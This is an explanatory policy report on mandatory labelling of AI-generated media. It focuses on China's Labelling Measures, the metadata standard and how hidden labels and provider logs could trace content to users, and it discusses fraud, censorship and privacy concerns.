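# Mandatory labelling of AI-generated media and state control of content

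## How AI-generated media is labelled, and why labels can matter to a state

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Many governments now require the companies that produce it and the platforms that carry it to mark it as artificial, and some also require this of the people who post it. China's current rules took effect on 1 September 2025. By March 2026 California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved such rules or were about to bring them into effect, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit of how platforms apply AI labels.

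AI-generated media can carry an explicit label, which people see or hear, or an implicit label, which is stored in the file's data, where software can read it but people do not notice it. The ordinary purpose of both is to stop people from mistaking something artificial for something real. Both could also help a government that wants to control what its citizens publish. Once explicit labels are compulsory, a post can violate the rules because it lacks one, and an implicit label may contain information about where the post came from. How much this matters depends on what the labels contain and on the legal penalties for leaving them out.

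### The harms that labelling addresses

Much synthetic media harms nobody. However, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST, describes how such media can speed up and worsen existing harms, including fraud, false information and non-consensual sexual images of real people.

Fraud is the easiest of these harms to count. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted AI-related scams separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI describes scams that use cloned voices, fake social-media profiles and forged identity documents. Mandatory labelling only partly addresses this fraud, because fraudsters can choose tools that don't add marks.

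Impersonation is not always done for money. During China's National Day holiday in 2024, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. The videos made him appear to complain about traffic and holiday schedules and swear at people. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the case and translates the Chinese rules. A clear label would have helped, because the harm came from listeners believing the voice was Lei's.

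Labels do much less to reduce the harm from intimate fakes, because a sexual image of a real person humiliates that person even when it is labelled as artificial. These fakes have become more common and disproportionately affect women and girls, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a summary of an international expert review.

In many countries, an official decides which news is false. In some cases the falsehood is clear. After an earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated widely. In March 2025, a user named Xu had an app's AI feature write a story about a top celebrity losing a fortune gambling abroad, then spread it across several platforms. Xu received eight days of administrative detention, a penalty that Chinese police can impose without a court.

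China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gives reasons for labelling that go beyond harm to individuals. Yu Yonghe, who heads its network technology bureau, explained them in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu cites disinformation and deepfake fraud, but also threats to social stability and national security. The last two are open to broad interpretation, so a rule based on them gives officials more discretion than a rule against fraud would.

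### The means of marking

The simplest method is a visible or audible label, such as a caption, a badge in the corner of a picture, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. It usually indicates only that AI made the content. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of marking methods, consider such labels useful for setting norms of disclosure where nobody means to deceive. The labels are weak against people who do mean to deceive, because those people can remove or forge them.

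Metadata is descriptive data that a file stores alongside its content. Cameras have long written it into photographs, and an AI tool can use it to record its own name and when it generated the file. Ordinary metadata has no protection, so anyone able to edit the file can rewrite it.

A signed provenance record is digitally signed metadata that describes where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. The signer, typically the company behind the tool, uses a secret key to compute a code that depends on both the record and the content. Anyone can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record or the content. C2PA is the open standard for these records, which users see as Content Credentials. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record but not whether the picture is true, and Young and colleagues point out that a viewer's trust should go no further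 than their trust in the signer.

A watermark here means a signal hidden in the content itself. An encoder changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later finds the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes one such system, which Google applies to all the images its AI generates. Watermarks usually hold less information than metadata. Some show only that a particular system made the content, while others hold a reference number that leads to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Young and colleagues also call this number a tracking ID. The owner of a watermark decides who may read it by keeping the decoder for its own staff, licensing it to chosen partners or releasing it to everyone.

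Text is harder to mark. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of next word, which leaves a pattern in long enough passages. OpenAI tested this method in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector caught 69.0% of marked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, before OpenAI strengthened the signal for languages where detection was weaker. Short answers and computer code often involve too few word choices for the method to work.

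### One image from generation to posting

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools in September 2026 for a hyperrealistic picture or video of a person walking down the street. They checked which marks each file carried, posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and looked again after 24 hours. The picture from ChatGPT shows how the four means work in practice.

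When ChatGPT generated the picture, the file received a signed C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The record can state which tool made the file and when. According to OpenAI, neither signal contains details about the user, the user's organisation or the prompt. The researchers found that the picture had no visible label to warn viewers at this stage, although the picture from Google's Gemini had one.

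A user who downloads the original file and doesn't alter it keeps both the metadata and the watermark. Ordinary handling of a file can accidentally remove the metadata, including the signature. The watermark tends to last longer because it is part of the picture, though enough alteration will make it undetectable too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) justifies using both on the grounds that the metadata carries the detail and the watermark may remain after the metadata is lost.

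Most viewers see the picture after it is posted, when labelling depends on whether the platform reads the marks. Instagram and X put a visible AI label on the ChatGPT picture, but TikTok did not. YouTube was tested only with videos. Across the experiment, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although free checking tools could find signals in 15 of the 17 files.

The researchers then downloaded their own posts where they could. Most of the original signals seemed to be gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files.

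Results of this kind quickly go out of date. In Indicator's audit earlier in 2026, which used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled just 15 of 105 synthetic images. In September it labelled 14 of 17 files. The two tests used different mixes of tools, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress. In either case, a post without a label may still be synthetic. A picture can also lose its marks without the user doing anything, so a law that treats a missing mark as the user's fault will sometimes blame the user wrongly.

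In China, the same picture would carry more information. The company behind the AI tool must put its name or code in the metadata, along with a content number unique to that piece of content. A platform that finds this hidden label must add a visible notice, and must add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata.

### The people and bodies involved

Six kinds of actor handle the mark or act on it. The model provider runs the AI system and applies the first marks. It may also keep a generation log, a record of which account produced which output and when, so it is the actor most likely to be able to link a file to a customer. The app store decides whether the provider's app reaches the public; in China it must ask whether an app generates synthetic content and check its labelling materials. The platform hosts the post, looks for marks and adds labels. *Governance of AI-Generated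 Content* (2026) found nine platforms, among them Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, that say they read signals in uploaded files. The user makes or posts the content and in some countries must declare that it is AI-generated.

The regulator and the police are outside this chain but can put pressure on every part of it. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes a rough division of work between them. The CAC concentrates on companies, checking that providers have registered and ordering app stores and platforms to take down services that do not label. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, concentrates on individuals who use AI to make fake news, and issues warnings, summonses and penalties. It is unclear how the two bodies pass cases to each other, which matters because the labelling rules give the CAC its view of the companies, while the police pursue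 individuals.

### Suppression and tracing

In the official announcement of the rules in March 2025, which zgm.cn reposted, Chinese officials gave labels two technical functions. One is to alert the public, and the other is to support supervision and the tracing of origin. The CAC said at the time that the rules would help settle "who generated it", and Yu writes of "end-to-end traceability". By Yu's figures, the main Chinese AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content within four months of the rules' start date.

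Like China, the EU is taking an interest in where media comes from. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes a similar shift in a draft of the EU's code of practice, from a simple notice towards an infrastructure that records the AI system, its provider, the time and the kind of edit. The important difference from China is that this list does not include the user.

One worry is that mandatory labelling provides grounds for suppressing speech. An official who wants a satirical video removed no longer has to find something wrong with its content if it lacks a required label. A missing label is quick to prove, and it is a violation even if the video is fair comment. Platforms can also act on missing labels without an official order. The Chinese platform Rednote, for example, warns users that it will restrict the distribution of unlabelled AI content and may suspend accounts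 for repeated or severe violations.

But labelling also gives authorities a milder option than deletion, since a platform can mark a doubtful video and leave it up. If officials apply the rule evenly, it will affect hoaxes and scams far more than satire. The disagreement is about enforcement. If unlabelled jokes about officials come down while unlabelled cat videos stay up, the missing label is a pretext for removing the jokes.

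The other worry is that a hidden identifier can lead to a speaker, even if it contains no name. If a content number matches an entry in the provider's generation log, and the log shows an account that the law ties to a verified identity, whoever can demand the log can trace the file to that person. Privacy advocates raised a broader form of this concern early. In *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*, the World Privacy Forum asked the US agency to attend to the "digital exhaust" that metadata can carry.

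OpenAI's description of its own signals is evidence that a mark need not contain personal data. The answer to the CAC's question about who generated the content may likewise be only a company's name. A platform that strips a file's metadata also strips the number, which undermines tracing as well as labelling. The worry remains, but it depends on logs and the power to open them at least as much as on the mark.

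### Capability, authority and documented use

Claims about either worry rest on three grades of evidence. Technical capability is what a system can do. For example, a watermark can carry a tracking ID in any country, whatever the government intends. Legal authority is what the law permits or requires. Under Article 12 of China's labelling rules, providers are to step up sharing of labelling information to help fight crime. This gives the police a legal opening, though the article does not mention handing over a user's identity. Documented use is a recorded case of an authority doing what the claim describes.

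The grades are easy to confuse, as Xu's detention shows. It is a documented case of the police punishing someone for an AI-made rumour, but it came almost six months before the labelling rules took effect. The stated offence was the rumour, and Geopolitechs does not explain how the police found Xu. The case is therefore some evidence of how China treats false news, but it does not show whether a hidden label has ever led the police to anyone. A lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, though, where the police seldom explain their methods.

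## What China's labelling rules require

China required labels on some synthetic media more than five years before its current rules took effect. This requirement first appeared in broader regulations that also imposed duties to control content and identify users. The newest rules, the Labelling Measures of 2025, are the only ones that deal solely with labels. They add to the earlier regulations without replacing them.

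### The first duties, 2019 to 2021

The earliest rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), cover online audio and video. The agency issued them that November with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 requires both companies and users to put a conspicuous mark on "non-authentic" audio or video that they make or spread using deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. A company that finds an unmarked item must stop transmitting it at once and may resume only after marking it.

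Labelling is a small part of the 19 articles, which also require companies to keep to the correct political direction, check users' real identities, refute rumours spread with synthetic media, keep logs and give inspectors data. Mok's (2020) summary for lawyers, *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services*, highlights the identity checks and rumour refutation but does not mention the label.

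Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what users see, followed in December 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Article 9, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, requires a company that discovers unlabelled synthetic content to add a label before the content may spread further. If the company discovers unlawful content, it must stop its spread, delete it, keep records and report it to the CAC.

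These rules also limit who may supply news. Under Article 13, companies may not generate fake news, and they may not spread news, even if it is true, from organisations outside a range that the state determines.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

Much of the present system is based on the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the CAC issued with the industry and police ministries in November 2022 and which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text in English as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

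Article 4 requires services to adhere to "the correct political direction, public opinion orientation, and values trends". "Public opinion orientation" is a Communist Party term for steering public debate along the Party's line.

Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis to make or spread information that other laws prohibit, or to engage in activities that those laws prohibit. Its examples of such activities range from violating other people's rights to endangering national security and harming "the image of the nation". Providers and users must not make or spread fake news either. The Provisions define "training data" and "immersive scenes" but not fake news, so officials have to decide what counts.

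Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's real identity through a mobile number, an identity card number, an organisation's registration code or the state's online identity service. Providers must not let unverified users publish.

Article 10, the broadest provision, requires providers to review both what users put into a tool and what comes out, using software or human reviewers. They must keep a database of features for recognising "illegal and negative content", and they must store network logs. When they find such content, they must deal with it, keep records and promptly report it to the authorities. They must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. "Negative" content is a broader category than illegal content. The duty also covers unpublished content, so a provider may have to report a picture that its user never showed to anybody.

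Article 11 also requires providers to refute rumours. A provider that discovers someone using its service to spread false information must act to dispel it, store the records and report to the CAC and other departments.

Article 16 requires providers to store logs and to attach marks that do not interfere with use. Today's implicit label originated in these marks. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, voice imitation, face generation and face swapping, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer users a way to add a label. Article 18 prohibits anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark.

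Under Article 21, the CAC, the telecommunications authorities and the police may inspect services. Providers must cooperate lawfully and give the inspectors "necessary technological, data, and other support and assistance". The article does not require a court order or specify whether the data includes a user's identity.

Three of the Provisions' 25 articles, Articles 16 to 18, cover labels, and the company that attaches the labels must also check identities, screen prompts and report users. This does not prove that the labels serve censorship, because the duties to screen and report would remain if the government repealed those three articles, and a provider can already report a user whose picture carries every required label. The Provisions also contain ordinary protections, requiring providers to tell users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice, and to offer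 a way to appeal and complain.

*Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, the January 2022 draft translated by Creemers (2022), required marks and logs so that published content could be "self-identified and traced". The final text keeps the marks and the logs but drops that statement of purpose. It also drops an order to halt unlabelled content until someone labels it, although the older rules on audio, video and recommendations contain similar orders and remain in force.

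The final text made the labelling duties slightly milder but gave the state more access to what providers know. The draft assigned inspections only to the CAC's offices, and the final text added the police and the telecommunications authorities. The final article on reviewing content also requires providers to report what they find to the authorities, which the draft article did not.

### The 2025 Measures and their technical standard

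In 2023 the government added interim measures for generative AI services, which also require labels. By then several sets of rules called for labels, but none specified in detail what a label should look like or contain. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies, again including the police ministry, issued the Labelling Measures, which supply those details.

AGORA provides an English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The companion national standard, GB 45438-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which sets out the technical methods for both kinds of label. OCPL describes it as China's first mandatory national standard on AI, with requirements as specific as the width of a visible mark.

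A provider must add an explicit label if its service is listed in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. For text, the label can go at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or beside the passage. For video, it must appear on the opening screen or around the player. If users can download the content, the downloaded file must also carry the explicit label. Every file also needs an implicit label in its metadata, even if nobody would mistake the content for something real.

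The standard allows some unobtrusive explicit labels. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, like a trademark sign. Audio can carry the short Morse code rhythm for "AI" instead of a spoken warning. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. In a question-and-answer document translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC explained that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

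A platform must check the metadata of what users upload and give them a way to declare AI content. It then sorts synthetic content into three categories, which determine the wording of the notice viewers see.

| Category | What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An implicit label in the metadata | The content is synthetic |
| Possible | No implicit label, but the user declares the content synthetic | The content may be synthetic |
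| Suspected | No implicit label and no declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected of being synthetic |

The rules in effect treat metadata as the best evidence that a file is AI-generated, even though ordinary metadata is easy to rewrite, as the previous section described. A file with the right metadata gets a more certain notice than one whose user admits to using AI, and a picture with "AI-generated" written across it may count only as suspected AI content.

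In all three cases the platform must also write its own information into the file. A post can therefore acquire an official mark because a platform's software flagged it as suspected AI content. The Measures contain no threshold for suspicion and no procedure for challenging it. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, criticises them for overlapping duties, uneven standards of performance and a lack of remedies.

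Chinese app stores must check an app's labelling materials before listing it, so a developer that ignores the rules may be unable to distribute the app through them.

Users who publish synthetic content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They may ask a provider for a copy without an explicit label, for instance for commercial work. The provider may agree once its user agreement states that the user is responsible for labelling, but it must log who received the copy and keep that log for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, and the user must add an explicit label before publishing.

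Article 10 of the Measures prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and from supplying tools or services for doing so. It also prohibits harming other people's rights through improper labelling, which could cover someone who marks a genuine video as fake. The word "maliciously" appears to allow innocent removal, such as cropping a picture. But Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which is still in force, bans removal without requiring malice. Someone who strips the metadata from an AI-made cartoon to stay anonymous may be able to argue that this was not malicious, but would still be violating the Provisions.

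On their own, the Measures resemble a fairly ordinary transparency rule. They don't list banned topics, require identity checks or order anything to be deleted, and they leave penalties to other laws. They apply to companies that the earlier rules already cover, and they take the scope of both kinds of label from the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Companies must also submit labelling materials when they register their algorithms or undergo security assessments. Any AI company offering these services to the Chinese public must therefore follow the earlier rules as well as the labelling requirements.

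### The official case and the compliance figures

The fullest official defence of the system is an article by the CAC's Yu Yonghe, translated by Geopolitechs. Yu says the rules carry out decisions of the Party's Central Committee and are a way to create a "clean and upright" internet. Yu also makes the more practical argument that many parties handle a fake as it spreads, so each should have a specific duty.

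Much of Yu's article is about keeping costs down. Yu writes that a record of every platform that carried a file would make tracing effective but would be expensive to store and process. The rules therefore keep information only about the last platform. If a video moves from Weibo to Douyin and then to Bilibili, its metadata should name Bilibili but does not have to name the other two.

Yu also writes that the rules do not require platforms to detect synthetic content, because many lack the ability. OCPL holds that platforms must actively look for it. The wording of the Measures fits Yu's account better, since the "suspected" category applies only once a platform has detected something. For audio and video, though, the 2019 rules do require companies to use technology that identifies non-authentic material, so a cautious platform has good reason to search for it even if Yu is right.

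Yu's figure of more than 150 billion labelled items comes from preliminary statistics and covers text, images, audio and video from Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen, Wenxin and other major AI services. Over the same four months, these services gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels, and Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu (Rednote), Weibo and other large platforms added prominent notices to more than 220 million items.

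These numbers show that the largest companies built labelling into their products quickly, but they don't measure how much synthetic content lacks a label, because Yu gives no total for comparison. Labelled files make up less than 1% of the 150 billion labelled items, so most of the items were probably chatbot answers and other material that never left the app as a file. In June 2026 OCPL's researcher still found many unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat that were clearly AI-made.

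Yu also cites a survey of internet users one month after the rules took effect. It was run by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which helped to produce the labelling guidance. The survey found that 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, which is easy to believe because the labels were new and conspicuous. It also found that 60% thought the labels worked as a warning and helped them recognise AI content, but this measures people's opinion of the labels rather than their ability to spot a fake. Yu also claims that false information now has less room to spread, but gives no measurement of this.

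Xinhua, the state news agency, goes further than Yu on tracing. Its article *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes the hidden metadata as a means of "tracing responsibility". It cites a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University as saying that the average time needed to trace responsibility fell from 72 hours to 12 in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news. If that is right, investigators have already used the metadata in a case about speech. Xinhua doesn't identify the case, however, or say whether investigators traced the fake news to a company, an account or a named person.

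### Social stability as the purpose

Hine and Floridi (2022) argued in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability* that the January 2022 draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability and could reduce online freedoms. They thought the draft showed that the Communist Party was prepared to protect itself against the particular threats of new technology.

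The CAC would probably not dispute the part about stability. Its explanatory note to the draft, which Creemers reproduces in Chinese, warns that criminals' use of deep synthesis harms the public and may even endanger national security and social stability. Yu lists the same two dangers four years later. The CAC differs from Hine and Floridi over whom stability protects, since they see a ruling party protecting itself. The Diplomat (2023) quotes the CAC's complaint that "unscrupulous people" use the technology to slander others and counterfeit their identities, and a rule against such misuse protects ordinary citizens.

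The final text of the Provisions gives their interpretation considerable support. Concern about fraud and impersonation does not explain why a face-swapping app must follow the correct political direction, or why harm to the nation's image belongs in the same article as harm to individuals. The final text also makes platforms responsible, through the duties to screen, report and refute. Their argument fits the Labelling Measures less well, because those contain no political test and apply equally to a cat video and a satire.

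The harm to freedom is harder to establish from legal texts, and Hine and Floridi describe it only as potential. Chinese law already banned the speech that the Provisions ban, so any further harm from labelling depends on how officials and companies use it.

### Rules added since the Measures took effect

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, the first law the Measures cite as their basis, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended law includes a general article on AI that covers research, ethics and risk monitoring. The detailed labelling duties remain in the CAC's rules and the national standard.

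Most of the new labelling duties concern particular products. Interim measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must meet the existing labelling duties and make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The measures ban output that encourages suicide or manipulates users emotionally. They also ban output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, according to Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

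On 3 April 2026, the CAC published a separate draft on digital humans, the animated figures that present products or answer questions on screen. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft would require a sign with the words "digital human" to stay visible for as long as the figure is in use, in addition to the ordinary AI labels. It would also forbid "virtual intimate relationships" with children, according to Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026). It was still a draft in August, when Chen (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, urged the authorities in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* to put it into effect soon. Chen praised its principle that whoever actually controls a digital human bears the final responsibility for it.

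Labelling and censorship are most closely linked in the rules for micro-dramas, serials with episodes of under 20 minutes that are hugely popular on Chinese phones. Since 1 September 2026, a micro-drama made with AI must carry a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規：AI微短劇須添提示標識* (2026). The full rules, in the National Radio and Television Administration's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026), also require every drama to follow the correct political direction and be reviewed before release. Broadcasters and platforms may review the cheapest productions themselves, but officials review the others. If the plot mainly concerns politics, religion, ethnic affairs, the courts or the police, the producer must register the project before filming and obtain a licence before release.

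## How a hidden label can lead to a person

China requires every AI-generated file to carry an implicit label, a short line of text with seven fields. One field holds a number that the AI company may be able to look up in its own records, so the label can lead to the user even though no field is meant for the user's name, account or phone number.

### The seven fields

A binding appendix to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard sets out the format of the hidden label. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the appendix into English. Software writes the label into the file's metadata under the keyword "AIGC", short for AI-generated content.

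| Field | What it holds | What a reader of the file can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, 2 or 3 | Whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content |
| ContentProducer | The provider's name or code | Which company to ask about the file's origin |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the item | Which item to ask that company about |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the provider | Possibly, whether someone has altered the file or the record |
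| ContentPropagator | The platform's name or code | Which platform last recorded the file |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item | Which item to ask that platform about |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Possibly, whether someone has altered the file or the record |

The ProduceID leads towards the account that generated a picture, and the PropagateID towards the account that posted it, which may belong to someone else. When a provider first writes the record, no platform has handled the file, so the provider copies its own name and number into the platform's fields. If those fields still match the provider's, probably no Chinese platform has added its details.

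A file may keep only one platform's record, so each new platform replaces the previous platform's details. The provider's fields are separate and can stay unchanged.

The standard requires the ProduceID to be unique, but it doesn't require it to be random. A company could use a random number that means nothing outside its own database, or it could build the number from the user's account number. In the second case, anyone who worked out the pattern could recognise pictures from the same account without seeing the company's log.

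The record has no field for the time of generation either. A 2023 official tagging guide, covered in Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), used a simpler format with the provider, the time and a content number. Under the current format, an investigator has to find the time in other metadata or ask the company.

Anyone with suitable software can read the fields. *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, from Digital Policy Alert, describes an official guide to image files adopted by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The guide specifies where to put the record in JPEG, PNG, GIF and other formats, and includes sample code for inserting it. Platforms can therefore find the label easily, but a journalist, an employer or a police officer can also read the content number. Linking that number to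 an account normally requires the provider's help.

### Forged records and individual providers

In the Chinese question-and-answer document that zgm.cn reposted, the CAC says the reserved fields can hold information for checking that the label is intact and matches the content. In the standard's example, a provider calculates a 40-character code from the file's metadata and stores it in ReservedCode1.

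That example offers limited protection. If the code depends only on the metadata, someone can copy a record and its code from one picture into another, and the code will still match. A forger could attach an innocent user's content number to an illegal picture this way. To prevent this, the provider has to calculate the code from both the metadata and the picture, using a secret key. TC260 adopted separate security guidance in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*, but the reserved fields remain optional under the standard.

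A careful investigator would therefore ask the provider for the picture originally linked to the number and compare it with the picture under investigation. If the provider has kept the number but deleted its copy of the picture, the number is weak evidence against anyone.

The file can point to a person without any log when the provider is an individual. The standard's definition of a provider includes individuals who offer an AI service to the public, such as someone who puts a face-swapping tool online. The ContentProducer field then contains that person's name or code. TC260 adopted coding rules for providers on 14 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. A code built from an identity number would expose the individual to anyone who recognised the pattern, while a code from a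 register would expose them only to people with access to the register. This affects people who run AI tools, not the much larger number who use them.

### From the number to an account holder

To identify an ordinary user, an investigator reads the ContentProducer field to find the company and gives that company the ProduceID. The company finds the matching entry in its generation log, which shows the account that produced the item. The account is tied to a phone number or identity number, which leads to the person.

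The last step is usually possible because, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, deep synthesis services must verify users' identities before giving them access. Someone who can generate a picture in a compliant Chinese app should therefore already have a verified account, even if they never post anything.

The labelling rules require a unique number for each item, but they don't expressly order providers to keep a record linking each number to an account. OCPL interprets the wider framework as requiring providers to log all the content they produce. That reading is plausible, and a company has practical reasons to store the link anyway, such as handling complaints. But the labelling rules alone don't guarantee that a provider will store the link, or still have it a year later.

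Even a complete log identifies only the account holder, who may not be the person who made the picture. Relatives share phones, and thieves take over accounts. An organisation can verify its account with a registration code, so the log may show only that somebody at the organisation made the picture. If an app runs on another company's model and the file names that company, its log may show only the app developer as the customer, so the investigator will also need the developer's log.

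### Logs of people who ask for unlabelled copies

Article 9 of the Labelling Measures requires a more specific log for users who receive a copy without an explicit label. In the Chinese text, this log must include information about the recipient. The English translation in AGORA omits this requirement and mentions only "relevant logs". HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the log must include recipient information.

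Article 9 requires the provider to keep the log for at least six months but sets no deadline for deleting it. It does not explicitly require the log to include the content number or the user's prompt. A provider could comply by recording only that a particular account received an unlabelled file, although a log without the number would be much less useful for tracing that file later.

There is a sensible reason to record users who ask for an unlabelled copy. A picture without a visible label is more likely to deceive people, so the police may want to know who had it if it later turns up in a fraud. But the log covers everyone who asked for such a copy, whatever their reason, including illustrators who dislike having a caption across their work and satirists who think it spoils the joke.

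Providers now offer the exception as an ordinary product feature. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video service from TikTok's owner ByteDance, gives free users visibly marked content and paying users unmarked content. Payment details could therefore provide a second way to identify the same person. Dramart, another ByteDance service, explains the legal requirements when it offers users an unmarked copy.

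The hidden label in a picture with no visible mark still contains the content number, and the provider has a record of the request, but a user might easily assume that the picture is anonymous. To avoid both the label and the record, some users turn to tools outside the Chinese rules. OCPL gives the example of Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service for overseas customers that produces output without visible marks by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country.

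### A satirical picture reposted abroad

Suppose Lin, who lives in Chengdu, uses a Chinese app to make a picture mocking a local official. Lin sends the original file to a friend, the friend passes it on, and a stranger abroad posts it on a foreign website. Chinese police obtain a copy and want to know who made it.

If the file still has its metadata, the police can see that the picture is AI-generated, which company's service produced it, and which content number the company gave it. The platform's fields repeat the company's details, so probably no Chinese platform recorded the file along the way. The police cannot learn from the required record that Lin made the picture, what Lin asked for, or that the friend ever had it.

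If the provider's log links the content number to an account, the police can trace the picture to Lin's verified phone number. The log may also show the time and the prompt, depending on what the company keeps. It does not include the friend or the stranger, but the police can reach Lin without finding out how the picture left China or asking the foreign website for anything.

This kind of tracing doesn't work if the file has lost its metadata. OCPL lists screenshots, format conversion, re-export from editing software and uploading to another platform as ways this can happen. Rijsbosch and colleagues' test of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube suggested that such losses are common, so a copy taken from a large foreign platform may be useless. The police would then need an earlier copy, perhaps from the friend's phone, or one from a website that leaves uploaded files intact.

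Without the number, the police would have to rely on other evidence. A visible caption or logo might identify the app. They could ask several providers to search for the picture, but this would work only if the providers had kept their users' output. They could also try to find and question the stranger.

If the friend posted Lin's picture on Weibo, and someone else downloaded it and posted it on Douyin, the police could find the account that made the picture and the account behind the Douyin post. But the file wouldn't lead them to the friend, because under the rule only the last platform stays in the record.

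Removing metadata takes little skill. Xinhua found tools and services on Chinese shopping sites that remove AI marks, starting at 9.9 yuan (about $1.40). People who know about hidden labels and are willing to break the rules on removing them can probably avoid being traced this way. Those who don't know about the labels, or who pass on the original file for its better picture quality, are more likely to be traced.

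### What the label adds to real-name accounts

A hidden label adds little when people post their own pictures, because Chinese platforms already know who their account holders are. If Lin had posted the picture on Weibo, the police could have asked Weibo for the account details. The label would have added only that Lin had also made it.

The label matters more when someone other than the maker posts the file, because the platform's records then lead only to the person who posted it. To find the maker without the label, the police would have to start with that person and question each earlier sender in turn. One deleted conversation or one sender abroad could end the search. The ProduceID lets the police skip these people. This is a particular risk for someone in China who supplies pictures to an activist abroad and deliberately avoids posting anything.

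A unique number in a hidden label leads the police to one company and one item. Without a label, the provider could sometimes still find Lin. Chinese providers must screen both prompts and output, so a company that stored them could search for the official's name or for similar pictures. But the police would first have to know which company to ask, and the company might find many pictures of the same official.

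The label makes tracing faster and more exact, and where a provider keeps no prompts or pictures, it may be the only way to find the maker. Saving effort could matter most in minor cases. Police may be willing to spend weeks finding the source of a large fraud, but they are less likely to trace a joke unless a single request to a company will identify who made it.

### Watermarks that carry a number

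Losing the metadata would matter less if a watermark also put the number in the picture itself. Watermarks are still optional in China, but in the article Geopolitechs translated, the CAC's Yu Yonghe says the agency plans to improve watermarking and develop ways for platforms to recognise one another's hidden labels. If those plans succeed, they could close some of the gaps in Lin's case.

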